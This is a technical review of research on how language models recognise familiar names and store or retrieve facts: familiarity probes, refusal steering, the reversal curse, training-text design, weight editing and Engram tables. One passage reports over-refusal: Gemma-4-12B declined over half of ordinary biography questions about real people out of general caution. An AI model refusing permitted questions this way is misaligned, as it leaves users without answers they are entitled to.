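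The signal distinguished the names of famous athletes from those of obscure real athletes as clearly as from invented names, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so it does not depend on invented names looking strange. But obscure names are both rarer and harder for the model to recall facts about, so this comparison still changes both factors at once.

The concentration measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, and the probes did so with 0.82 to 0.91. If only familiarity mattered, the two groups should look alike. Some of the separation probably comes from the form of the names, though a model may also have seen an obscure athlete's name a few times.

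Brzezinka tested whether, among the famous athletes, the signal distinguished those the model answered correctly about from those it got wrong. This comparison comes closest to holding familiarity constant while recall varies. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes in both groups, the concentration measures scored 0.68 to 0.78, about what picking the best layer can produce by chance. The probes scored 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. With 42 athletes, these results do not rule out that the activity contains information about correctness, but any such information is much harder to find than familiarity.

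Brzezinka compared these results with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Semantic entropy was worse at separating famous from invented athletes (0.71 to 0.83) but scored up to 0.87 at detecting wrong answers. The 0.87 covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, about whom the models could hardly be right. A signal that measured only familiarity might also have scored well on this task, so the result does not show that semantic entropy is better at detecting errors about famous people.

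Ferrando and colleagues found a different kind of signal for errors. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, one latent, read after the question but before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding refusals. In ordinary text, this latent responds to, for example, a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, and it is much less reliable than the signal for familiar names.

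### A signal that the models rarely act on

If the Bielik models used their familiarity signal, they should often have declined to describe the invented athletes. But of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or nonexistent people, only two were refusals, both from the 11B model, and one was hedged.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it does not prevent them. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Some of those 7 were probably unfamiliar to Gemma, which was fully correct about only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. Its familiarity signal was also weaker for Polish athletes and musicians than for cities and writers, which is consistent with the signal reflecting a model's training data rather than how well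 known a person is in Poland.

### From famous to forgotten

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up also from July 2026, covers the range between famous and invented names. It uses 1,200 real Polish entities at ten levels of popularity, based on Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The study trained probes to tell the most popular entities from the invented ones in twelve models from four families, then applied the probes across the whole range.

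In Bielik and PLLuM, the model families trained specifically on Polish, the familiarity score rose with an entity's popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. The correlations were at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, even though probes on these models also separated real entities from invented ones. Model size did not explain the difference, since the correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 between the 1.7B and 14B versions of Qwen3. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

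Exposure to Polish text therefore probably produces the gradation, but as in other frequency studies, the effect could come from the names or from the facts. Spelling also contributes. A simple classifier using only short letter sequences separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes in the largest model of each family.

Accuracy also rose with popularity. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of entities and 68% of the time for the most popular tenth. Across the full range, its familiarity probe predicted which entities it would mostly get wrong with an AUROC of 0.76. The probe also added some information beyond popularity. This is compatible with the weak results within the famous group, because familiarity can indicate that a model will probably answer questions about an obscure writer incorrectly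 without indicating which claims about a famous footballer are false.

Brzezinka also tested whether the signal depends on the language of the question. In six models, the study replaced the Polish "Kim jest" with "Who is" and left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their AUROC in the other. When the test also used different names, the probes kept 98–100% in the Bielik models but only 74–93% in the Gemma models. Since each name was spelled the same way in both languages, the experiment cannot show whether the signal reflects a familiar string or a familiar entity. Asking about "Warsaw" instead of "Warszawa" would come closer to separating the two.

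### Steering refusal in both directions

The follow-up tested the effect of familiarity on refusal in Gemma-4-12B, again with 42 athletes in each group. Brzezinka subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, scaled the result to a length of 1, and added this direction d at layer 30:

h_new = h + α · rms(h) · d, with rms(h) = ‖h‖ / √3840

The hidden state h has 3,840 numbers, and ‖h‖ is its length. Setting α to −24 therefore adds a vector 39% as long as the hidden state, pointing away from familiarity. This raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Setting α to +8, which adds a vector 13% as long as the hidden state, lowered the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up biographies for them instead. Random vectors of the same length produced no refusals and often garbled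 the text.

These vectors were much shorter than those in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, although Brzezinka added them at every token rather than at a few selected ones. The result also did not come simply from pushing a general refusal mechanism. Brzezinka derived a separate direction at layer 44 from the model's actual refusals, and it pointed a different way. Moving against this direction reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but moving along it did not make the model refuse to discuss famous ones.

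The steering results show that the familiarity direction can control refusal, but they don't establish what the direction represents. Brzezinka derived it by comparing famous names with obscure and invented ones, so it may combine the frequency of the name, its spelling and the availability of facts. The study also measured the direction on the same athletes it used to test the steering. Showing that the model normally uses this direction to determine whether to refuse would require a smaller intervention on new names, applied only just after the model has processed the question.

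Whether Gemma-4-12B declines to answer also depends on more than familiarity. In the larger dataset, it declined 52–64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their probes distinguished real from invented names at least about as well as Gemma's did.

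## How training produces word association or usable facts

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained on text that wasn't designed for research, so researchers could only estimate what information about an entity the text contained, and in what form. To find out which texts produce a usable fact, researchers invent facts, write sentences about them and train a model on those sentences. Often they fine-tune a model that can already use language, which means training it a little further.

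### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on facts about invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and after it for another. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact was written in 30 wordings that kept the same order. When questions followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name for 96.7% of the descriptions and the correct description for 50% of the names. Its accuracy was 0.1% or lower when questions reversed that order.

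Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data, so it had not learned the reverse direction even weakly. Adding training examples about other celebrities, with their facts in both orders, did not help. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. The failure more likely comes from how the model is trained. A sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains it to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film.

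Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they asked for the child of each of those parents, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the problem was hard to notice at first because web text probably contains the most common facts in both directions.

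*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" may not be a valid inverse of "A is B". A robin is a bird, but a model that always completed "A bird is" with "a robin" would have learned something false.

A model may also answer a reversed question correctly without having learned the reversed fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, replicated the reversal failure with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. But when they fine-tuned the model on a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, it did better than chance on reversals. They suggest that the model used related facts. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may get from eagles to birds because it associates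 both with wings.

Small changes to the training text can also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about Alice's husband. A model with one billion parameters then answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, up from almost none. They proved why this can work for a network with a single layer. If the network is trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob", it scores every candidate for Bob's wife equally. The extra sentences train it to predict each name from itself, and the simplest weights that fit both kinds of sentence also predict Alice as Bob's wife. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it doesn't show that a model could learn to reverse a relation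 without that representation.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines whether a model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions has learned one fact or two. The models it studied were trained by filling in blanks. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never blanked out the name, so that the models never had to work it out from the description. The models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. In the left-to-right model, a linear probe could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one.

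Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the two directions look like separate entries. They looked only for linear connections, so a nonlinear one may exist. Their result still supports the doubt raised by symmetry tests on edited facts.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

The order and wording of the text also determine whether a model can answer questions in the original direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with the same questions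 about the other half, whose details the models had seen only in the biographies.

A model with GPT-2's design, trained on one biography per person, learned to predict the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, with 33% correct. The researchers then varied the biographies and repeated the experiment.

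| Biographies per person | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the words, and probes suggest why. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to read a person's employer from the hidden states of a model that had seen one biography per person. The probe succeeded only 2% of the time at most positions in the text, but almost always at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently linked Meta to someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT, not to Anya. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly at the end of the name, where the standard account of recall places them, before the text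 had mentioned any of them.

Models can learn a way of storing or using facts from text about some people and apply it to others, so not every fact needs its own variations. When only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for those with just one. When training included the questions about half of the people from the start, a model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person.

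A language model may be able to recall a fact when asked directly but unable to use it in inference. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could give everyone's birth month and fine-tuned them to say whether that month was even or odd. After 25,000 training examples, the models still failed for people outside those examples unless they wrote out the month first. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year by itself. When models compared two people's attributes using a ranking of 100 options, their accuracy stayed close to chance even after 2.5 million examples.

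Writing out intermediate steps avoids much of this problem. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length use facts learned in fine-tuning more flexibly than models trained only on more varied data.

### More realistic documents

Template biographies differ from most of the text used to train language models. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated documents about invented events in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They also produced fact sheets listing the people, places and details of each event. In their experiments, 5% of the training examples came from this material and the rest from ordinary web text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, which they had used to write the documents, could not answer without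 access to those documents.

Training on the varied documents raised the scores most, and training on the fact sheets raised them least, although the models had memorized most of the sheets. A person would probably find the sheets easiest to learn from. The comparison is not quite fair, because the training set had only about 66 sheets, so the models saw each one far more often. Still, like the biographies, it shows that a model can learn to reproduce a text word for word without learning to answer questions about it.

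The experiment also shows how easily a researcher can mistake higher scores for evidence of learned facts. Scores rose almost as much on questions about events that the models had never trained on. The models may have learned what these invented stories tend to be like, which would help them choose a plausible answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate this effect from factual memorization.

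### The capital of Andoria

Guessing of this kind is much less of a problem in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because an invented country's name doesn't suggest its capital. They made up 20 countries, gave each one a capital, and matched every capital with an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion.

They wrote two versions of the training text. The direct version states each fact in ten wordings, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The indirect version conveys each fact through a temporary attribute. In one type of passage, four cities each have a color, and the last sentence gives the color of Andoria's capital. If Copperton is green and the capital of Andoria is green, then Copperton must be the capital. The colors and the other three cities change at random, so a color has no meaning outside its passage.

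The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on one version or the other and then calculated two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Northbridge | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.90 after "is" and 0.85 after "is not", and gives Northbridge, which stands for any wrong city, 0.001 after "is". The comparison ratio is 900 (0.90/0.001), so the model has learned which city goes with Andoria. The negation ratio is only 1.06 (0.90/0.85), so the model is almost as likely to produce Copperton when the sentence denies the fact as when it affirms it. Zhang and colleagues take this pattern to indicate co-occurrence. If the probability after "is not" were 0.01, the negation ratio would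 be 90, as one would expect from a model that had learned the fact. If both ratios were close to 1, the model would have learned neither the association nor the fact.

After direct training, the comparison ratio was high and the negation ratio was close to 1, even with the ten wordings. After indirect training, both ratios were well above 1. Both versions started from the same models, so the difference can't be due to the trouble language models can have with negation in general.

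The next tests measured whether the models could use the facts. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly when given five solved examples before each one.

| Test | Example | Direct text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | What is Andoria's capital? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | Which country has Copperton as its capital? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
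| Indirect reasoning | Which runs faster, Copperton's animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step question | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The two-step result is the most striking, because the model trained on direct text could answer each step separately. Choosing between two animals at random would give about 50%, so the score for indirect reasoning is less impressive than it looks. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better when trained on direct text, scoring 42.5 on multiple choice and 35 on two-step questions.

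Most of the direct sentences about capitals put the city before the country, so the model trained in both directions. Its reverse score of 52.5 therefore does not contradict the reversal curse, and is surprisingly low.

Zhang and colleagues also tested real facts from MQuAKE-T, a dataset of recent additions to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of questions that combine several facts after fine-tuning on the dataset's direct statements, and 74.6% after fine-tuning on indirect passages. On single facts, the two versions scored within a point of each other. The 13.3-point gap on combined facts is smaller than the gap for the invented countries, perhaps because many of the facts were not new to the model, which answered 81.3% of the single-fact questions correctly before any fine-tuning.

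### Resetting the upper layers

The researchers reset the fine-tuned layers to their earlier values, starting from the bottom or the top of the network, to see where the models had stored what they learned. Answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers after direct training, but on the lowest third after indirect training. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers store word co-occurrence and the lower layers store factual associations, although other studies disagree about which layers do what.

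The researchers used this result to improve training on direct text. They argue that such training works poorly because a model quickly learns to predict the sentences from co-occurrence, after which its error can fall no further and more training does not teach it the fact. So they fine-tuned a model on the direct text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it on the same text again. The lower layers kept what they had learned, while the reset raised the error so that the model could continue learning.

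For Llama 3 8B, this raised the multiple-choice score from 58.2 to 71.3 and the two-step score from 38.8 to 51.2. The score also rose from 61.3 to 66.2 on the MQuAKE-T questions that combine facts, and from 30.9 to 33 on questions about real Wikipedia articles. Training only the lowest third from the start hardly changed the two-step score and lowered the multiple-choice score to 51.2.

Zhang and colleagues think the lower layers learned the co-occurrence when no other layers were available. If so, what a layer stores depends on its training as well as its position. The results don't include a run that resets a different set of layers, which would show whether the choice of layers matters or whether any similar reset helps.

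### What the colored cities might teach

The dataset has only 40 facts and 20 two-step questions about them. The multiple-choice test is a more serious problem. Two of the three templates for the indirect text are themselves multiple-choice questions, and according to the paper's appendix, training on them makes a high score on this test "meaningless". The researchers also chose the learning rate and the number of passes through each text that gave the best multiple-choice score. The contrast between 58.2 and 98.8 should therefore carry little weight.

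The indirect text also probably doesn't remove co-occurrence. Within one passage, Copperton is no more closely tied to Andoria than the three other cities are, but it has to appear in every passage about Andoria's capital, while the other cities change. A program that counted which city shares the most passages with each country, like the one Kang and Choi tested, would get the capitals right.

Indirect text changes the task. In direct text, the model can reduce its error by producing "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is". In a passage about colors, it has to predict "green" after "The capital city of Andoria is colored in". To do that, it must identify the capital without naming it, then find that city's color earlier in the passage. A two-step question requires almost the same steps, but with an animal instead of a color. The passages may therefore have given the model practice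 in using a fact as an intermediate step, and a model that had stored the fact in the same form without this practice might fail at two-step questions.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is the reset experiment. There the model trained only on direct sentences, so it had no practice with intermediate steps, yet its two-step score still rose by 12 points. This suggests that how a model stores a fact matters. But the indirect text raised the score by 54 points, and practice may explain much of that larger gain.

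### Learning the fact and learning how to retrieve it

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee directly tested the effect of practice with different ways of asking for the same fact, which they call request forms. They split training into two stages so that this practice came before the facts they later tested.

In the first stage, one copy of the small model Pythia-410M trained on 1,000 invented capitals in five forms: a statement, a question, a dialogue, an instruction and a label such as "Capital of A: B". Another copy trained on the same amount of text about the same capitals, but only in statements. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical statements about 1,000 new capitals. Any difference in how they retrieved the new capitals therefore had to come from the first stage.

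| Request for a new capital | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well when tested with the training sentence, but one failed when the prompt used a colon. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help that copy. The first stage did not need to contain useful information. Accuracy on the list form with a hyphen was still 63.9% when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 90% when it covered currencies instead of capitals.

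Neither copy was trained on any of the forms with a colon or a possessive, but some of these were close to trained forms. The list form differs from one of the five trained forms only by its hyphen. The last two forms in the table share no pair of consecutive tokens with any trained form, and results on them improved much less. So the first stage taught the model to respond to particular endings rather than to retrieve facts on request in general.

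Jang and colleagues also found that the model's hidden state just before the answer separates requests that work from those that fail. When they copied this state from a request that worked into the same place in the list form, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. States from requests about other countries also worked, and states from requests about currencies or populations worked almost as well, while random states had no effect. Copying the state from the list form into the training sentence reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. The state therefore seems to signal that an answer should come next, without specifying which one.

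This state also matters during learning. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the statements the same but shifted the state toward the one that other request forms produce while the model learned the new facts. Afterward, with no intervention, the model completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% when it had learned without the shift and 10% when it had learned with random shifts.

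These results make it risky to infer from a failed question that a model has learned only word association. Both copies saw the capitals in the same training sentences, but one could retrieve them in several ways and the other in hardly any. The results still don't show that either copy had learned a factual association in the full sense, because every test gave the country and asked for the capital, and none required an inference. The copy that saw only statements behaves much like a phrase memory. Across 16 request forms, its accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four did.

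The form of the request alone cannot explain the Andoria results either. Zhang and colleagues ended both their simple and their two-step questions with "Answer:", and the model trained on direct text got all the simple ones right, so it could evidently retrieve an answer after that ending. But it could not find the capital in the middle of a question and use it to reach the animal. If lack of practice is the reason, the model lacked practice with this intermediate step rather than with the "Answer:" ending.

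An experiment could settle this by combining the two designs. One model would first train on color passages about some countries, and another on direct statements about the same countries. Both would then learn about Andoria and Copperton only from direct statements. If the model trained on color passages did much better on two-step questions about Andoria, the passages must have taught it how to use facts. If both did equally badly, each fact would need its own indirect passages, as the explanation by Zhang and colleagues implies. The first outcome is plausible because, in the biographies, varied text about some people also helped with others.

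It is uncertain how much of this applies to current models. The models in the request-form study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their earlier training affected the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, retrieved 60.3% of the capitals through the list form without any practice in the first stage. Training data with trillions of tokens contains most request forms many times. Yet Calderon and colleagues found a related gap in the leading models they tested. These models had encoded only a few percentage points fewer of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages than from popular ones, but their recall of those facts was often more than 25 points lower. Popular facts appear in more wordings and in both directions, the kind of variation that helped in the controlled experiments, but they also appear more often.

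## Removing or isolating memorized phrases inside a model

If a model stores memorized phrases separately from facts, researchers should be able to remove the phrases without losing the facts. One group tried this by editing the weights of a trained model. Another designed a model that looks up short phrases in a separate table, which the researchers could switch off.

### Flat directions in the weights

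In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is high in directions where moving the weights sharply increases the model's prediction error.

Curvature is high around a single memorized passage, because small changes to certain weights stop the model from reproducing the exact wording. But each passage depends on different directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others, its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 2 for every text has an average of 2. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for memorized passages in directions that are nearly flat on average.

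A large model has far too many directions to measure one by one, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that enter it and the gradients g, which show how the error responds to changes in its output. Averaging over tokens gives two matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

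The eigenvectors v of A are the main patterns in what enters the matrix, and their eigenvalues μ show how strong each pattern is. G has eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ. Each combination of a u and a v picks out one component of W:

size of component = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, estimated curvature = λᵢμⱼ

The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until they made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. They had chosen these layers by testing different ones on memorized passages.

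| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model could reproduce nearly all the test passages. Afterward, it exactly reproduced 3.4% of 48-token passages from its training data and 16.1% of historical quotations, for which it had to supply the last eight tokens. A competing method uses examples of memorized text to learn which parameters to switch off. After that method was applied, the model still reproduced 6% of the passages and 60% of the quotations, which were unlike the method's examples.

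Exact reproduction is a strict standard for long passages. If errors were independent, a model that got each token wrong 7% of the time would complete only about 3% of 48-token passages. The result for quotations is more convincing, because it would take an error rate of about 20% per token to produce the observed drop in eight-token endings. Some text also survived the edit. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6.

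The importance of the curvature itself is also uncertain. A standard compression technique that removes the smallest components of a matrix, without considering curvature, left 3% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with about the same loss of general text quality as the curvature method. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with one billion parameters, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the standard technique.

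The edit reduced closed-book scores much more than open-book scores, so it mainly affected the model's recall of facts rather than its ability to use them. Rare facts were affected most: accuracy fell by 78% for the CEOs of companies, but changed by a few points at most for common relations, such as a country's largest city. The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

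Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized simple sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized weights that few other tasks use, but they cannot tell which. Facts raise the same ambiguity. A direction that the model uses only for one company's CEO will look flat whether it stores a sentence or a factual association. This is because the method sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, and memorized passages and rare facts both have narrow uses.

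The edited model scored almost as well on logical reasoning as before, but these scores measure only whether the final answer is correct. In an example that the paper presents as improved reasoning, the edited model reaches the right answer through a wrong intermediate step.

### A lookup table for short phrases

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, a lookup that gives short phrases a separate place before training starts. It is meant to spare the model from rebuilding names and set phrases over several layers. The researchers call this approach conditional memory.

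Suppose a model has just read "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. At "Wales", Engram works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales"), ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, turns each of these n-grams into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. Two n-grams sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
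3. The model fetches these rows, whose contents it learned during training, and joins them into one vector, e. This vector is the same wherever the phrase appears.
4. The model compares e with the current hidden state h to calculate a gate α between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the information from the table by the gate and adds the result to the hidden state.

Leaving out a small step that mixes in neighboring positions, the last two steps are

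α = σ(ĥ · k̂ / √d), with k = W_K e

h_new = h + αW_V e

Here ĥ and k̂ are h and k rescaled to a standard size, d is the number of entries in h, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. A match score of 2 inside the brackets gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The hidden state contains information from earlier in the text, so the model can use a phrase's row in one sentence and mostly ignore it in another.

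Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, including 5.7 billion in Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. They compared it with a model of the same size that had no tables but more "experts", alternative MLP blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token. The Engram model did better on every benchmark, but its gains were not mainly on facts. It gained 5 points on BBH, which tests reasoning, and 1.9 on TriviaQA, which tests trivia. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' questions about popular and obscure entities, it scored 19.4, compared with 19.2 for the model without tables.

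The researchers think the tables reduce the work the early layers have to do. At the last token of a name, the Engram model's hidden state at layer 5 was most similar to the other model's hidden state at about layer 12.

Their examples show the gate opening at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way". An open gate therefore doesn't show that the words refer to something a model could store facts about. The examples are also selective, because the model calculates eight gates for each token and the researchers showed the ones that best matched such patterns.

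DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), the tables have 196 billion parameters and the rest of the model has 552 billion. The tables now also cover runs of four tokens.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this model's gates on 4,000 PopQA questions in *Let the Gate Decide*. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" but 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Gates were generally larger for rarer n-grams, whereas a signal of familiarity would be expected to be larger for common ones. Perhaps the rest of the network has learned common phrases well enough without the table. The gates also depended heavily on context. For "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear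 reason".

### Switching off the table

Cheng and colleagues tested what the tables contribute by switching off their output in the trained model. The model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that removing the tables' contents in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered its accuracy on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

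Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. But its table may instead hold something like addresses for facts stored elsewhere. At "Pianoplayers", the table could supply a vector that identifies the novel, and later layers would use that vector to find the author in their own weights. Switching off the table would then make the facts unreachable without removing them. Either role is compatible with the standard account of recall.

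A milder intervention leaves the same ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues stored the tables at very low precision, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of entities and 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. The model's answer for who wrote *The Pianoplayers* changed from Anthony Burgess to Ellen Gilchrist. The new answer was still an author, but the low precision could have degraded either the stored fact or the address used to retrieve it.

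The model also never trained with the table switched off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and because of it they focus on factual questions and reading comprehension, where they consider the results clearest. The good results on reading comprehension show that the model didn't break down completely, but they may exaggerate the contrast with factual questions. C3, the reading test with the best result (93%), is multiple-choice, so even a damaged model can earn points by guessing, whereas TriviaQA, the factual test with the worst result (29%), requires the exact answer.

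The comparison model without tables did almost as well on PopQA, so ordinary layers can learn about as many of these facts. This result doesn't show where the Engram model stored them.

### A table of random numbers

An experiment with images shows that switching off part of a model can be misleading. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) added Engram to a model that generates images one token at a time. It measured quality with FID, which scores how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). Fixing Engram's gate at 0 worsened FID from 4.89 to 115, which seems to show that the model depended on what its table had stored.

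The researchers then trained a new model with random numbers in the table, kept unchanged during training. In a larger evaluation, this model scored 2.53, compared with 2.43 for the one with a learned table. So the contents of the table made little difference, as long as the model had trained with them. Fixing the original model's gate at 0.1 slightly improved its score, to 4.49, so the model did not need to adjust the gate to the context.

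They also used tokens from other images to look up entries in the trained model's table. Tokens from images of the same class and of a different class changed the model's predictions by almost the same amount (divergences of 0.215 and 0.216). Replacing the learned table with random numbers after training changed the predictions far more (4.03). The trained model therefore relied on the table, but the table did not seem to supply information specific to the subject of the image.

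A random table can still be useful because each n-gram retrieves its own vector, and the rest of the network can learn what to do with it. In a language model, such a table would identify n-grams without storing facts about them, which makes it a good control for the Engram results. If a model with a random table answered PopQA questions as well as one with a learned table, the facts would have to be elsewhere in the network. The learned rows would have to contribute more than the n-gram's identity if the model with the random table did much worse.

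To control for the mismatch between training and testing, researchers could also remove the table, train the model a little further on text that doesn't mention the tested entities, and then repeat the questions. Any facts the model recovered could not have been stored only in the table.

The image results may not carry over to language. The model had only about 177 million parameters, and its evaluation included no questions about facts. No version with a table beat the version without one, whereas Engram improves predictions in language models.

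It doesn't always do so, however. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two language models that learned to keep their gates almost closed, so removing the tables had almost no effect. The released versions of the models don't include the tables. One suggested reason the gates stayed almost closed is that the tables were too small, which forced common and rare n-grams to share rows.

### Writing a fact into the table

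Editing provides better evidence that a table can carry a fact. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar n-gram table, by changing only the table. Like ROME, it first searched for a vector that would make the model give the new answer when added at the last token of the name. It then adjusted the rows that different wordings of the question retrieve, so that the changes added up to approximately that vector. A penalty discouraged large changes to rows that much other text also uses.

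After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the model favored the new answer in 99.5% of cases, and in 97% when the question used wording not used in the edit. When the researchers switched off the changes for a particular fact, the model usually favored the original answer again. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes had no effect.

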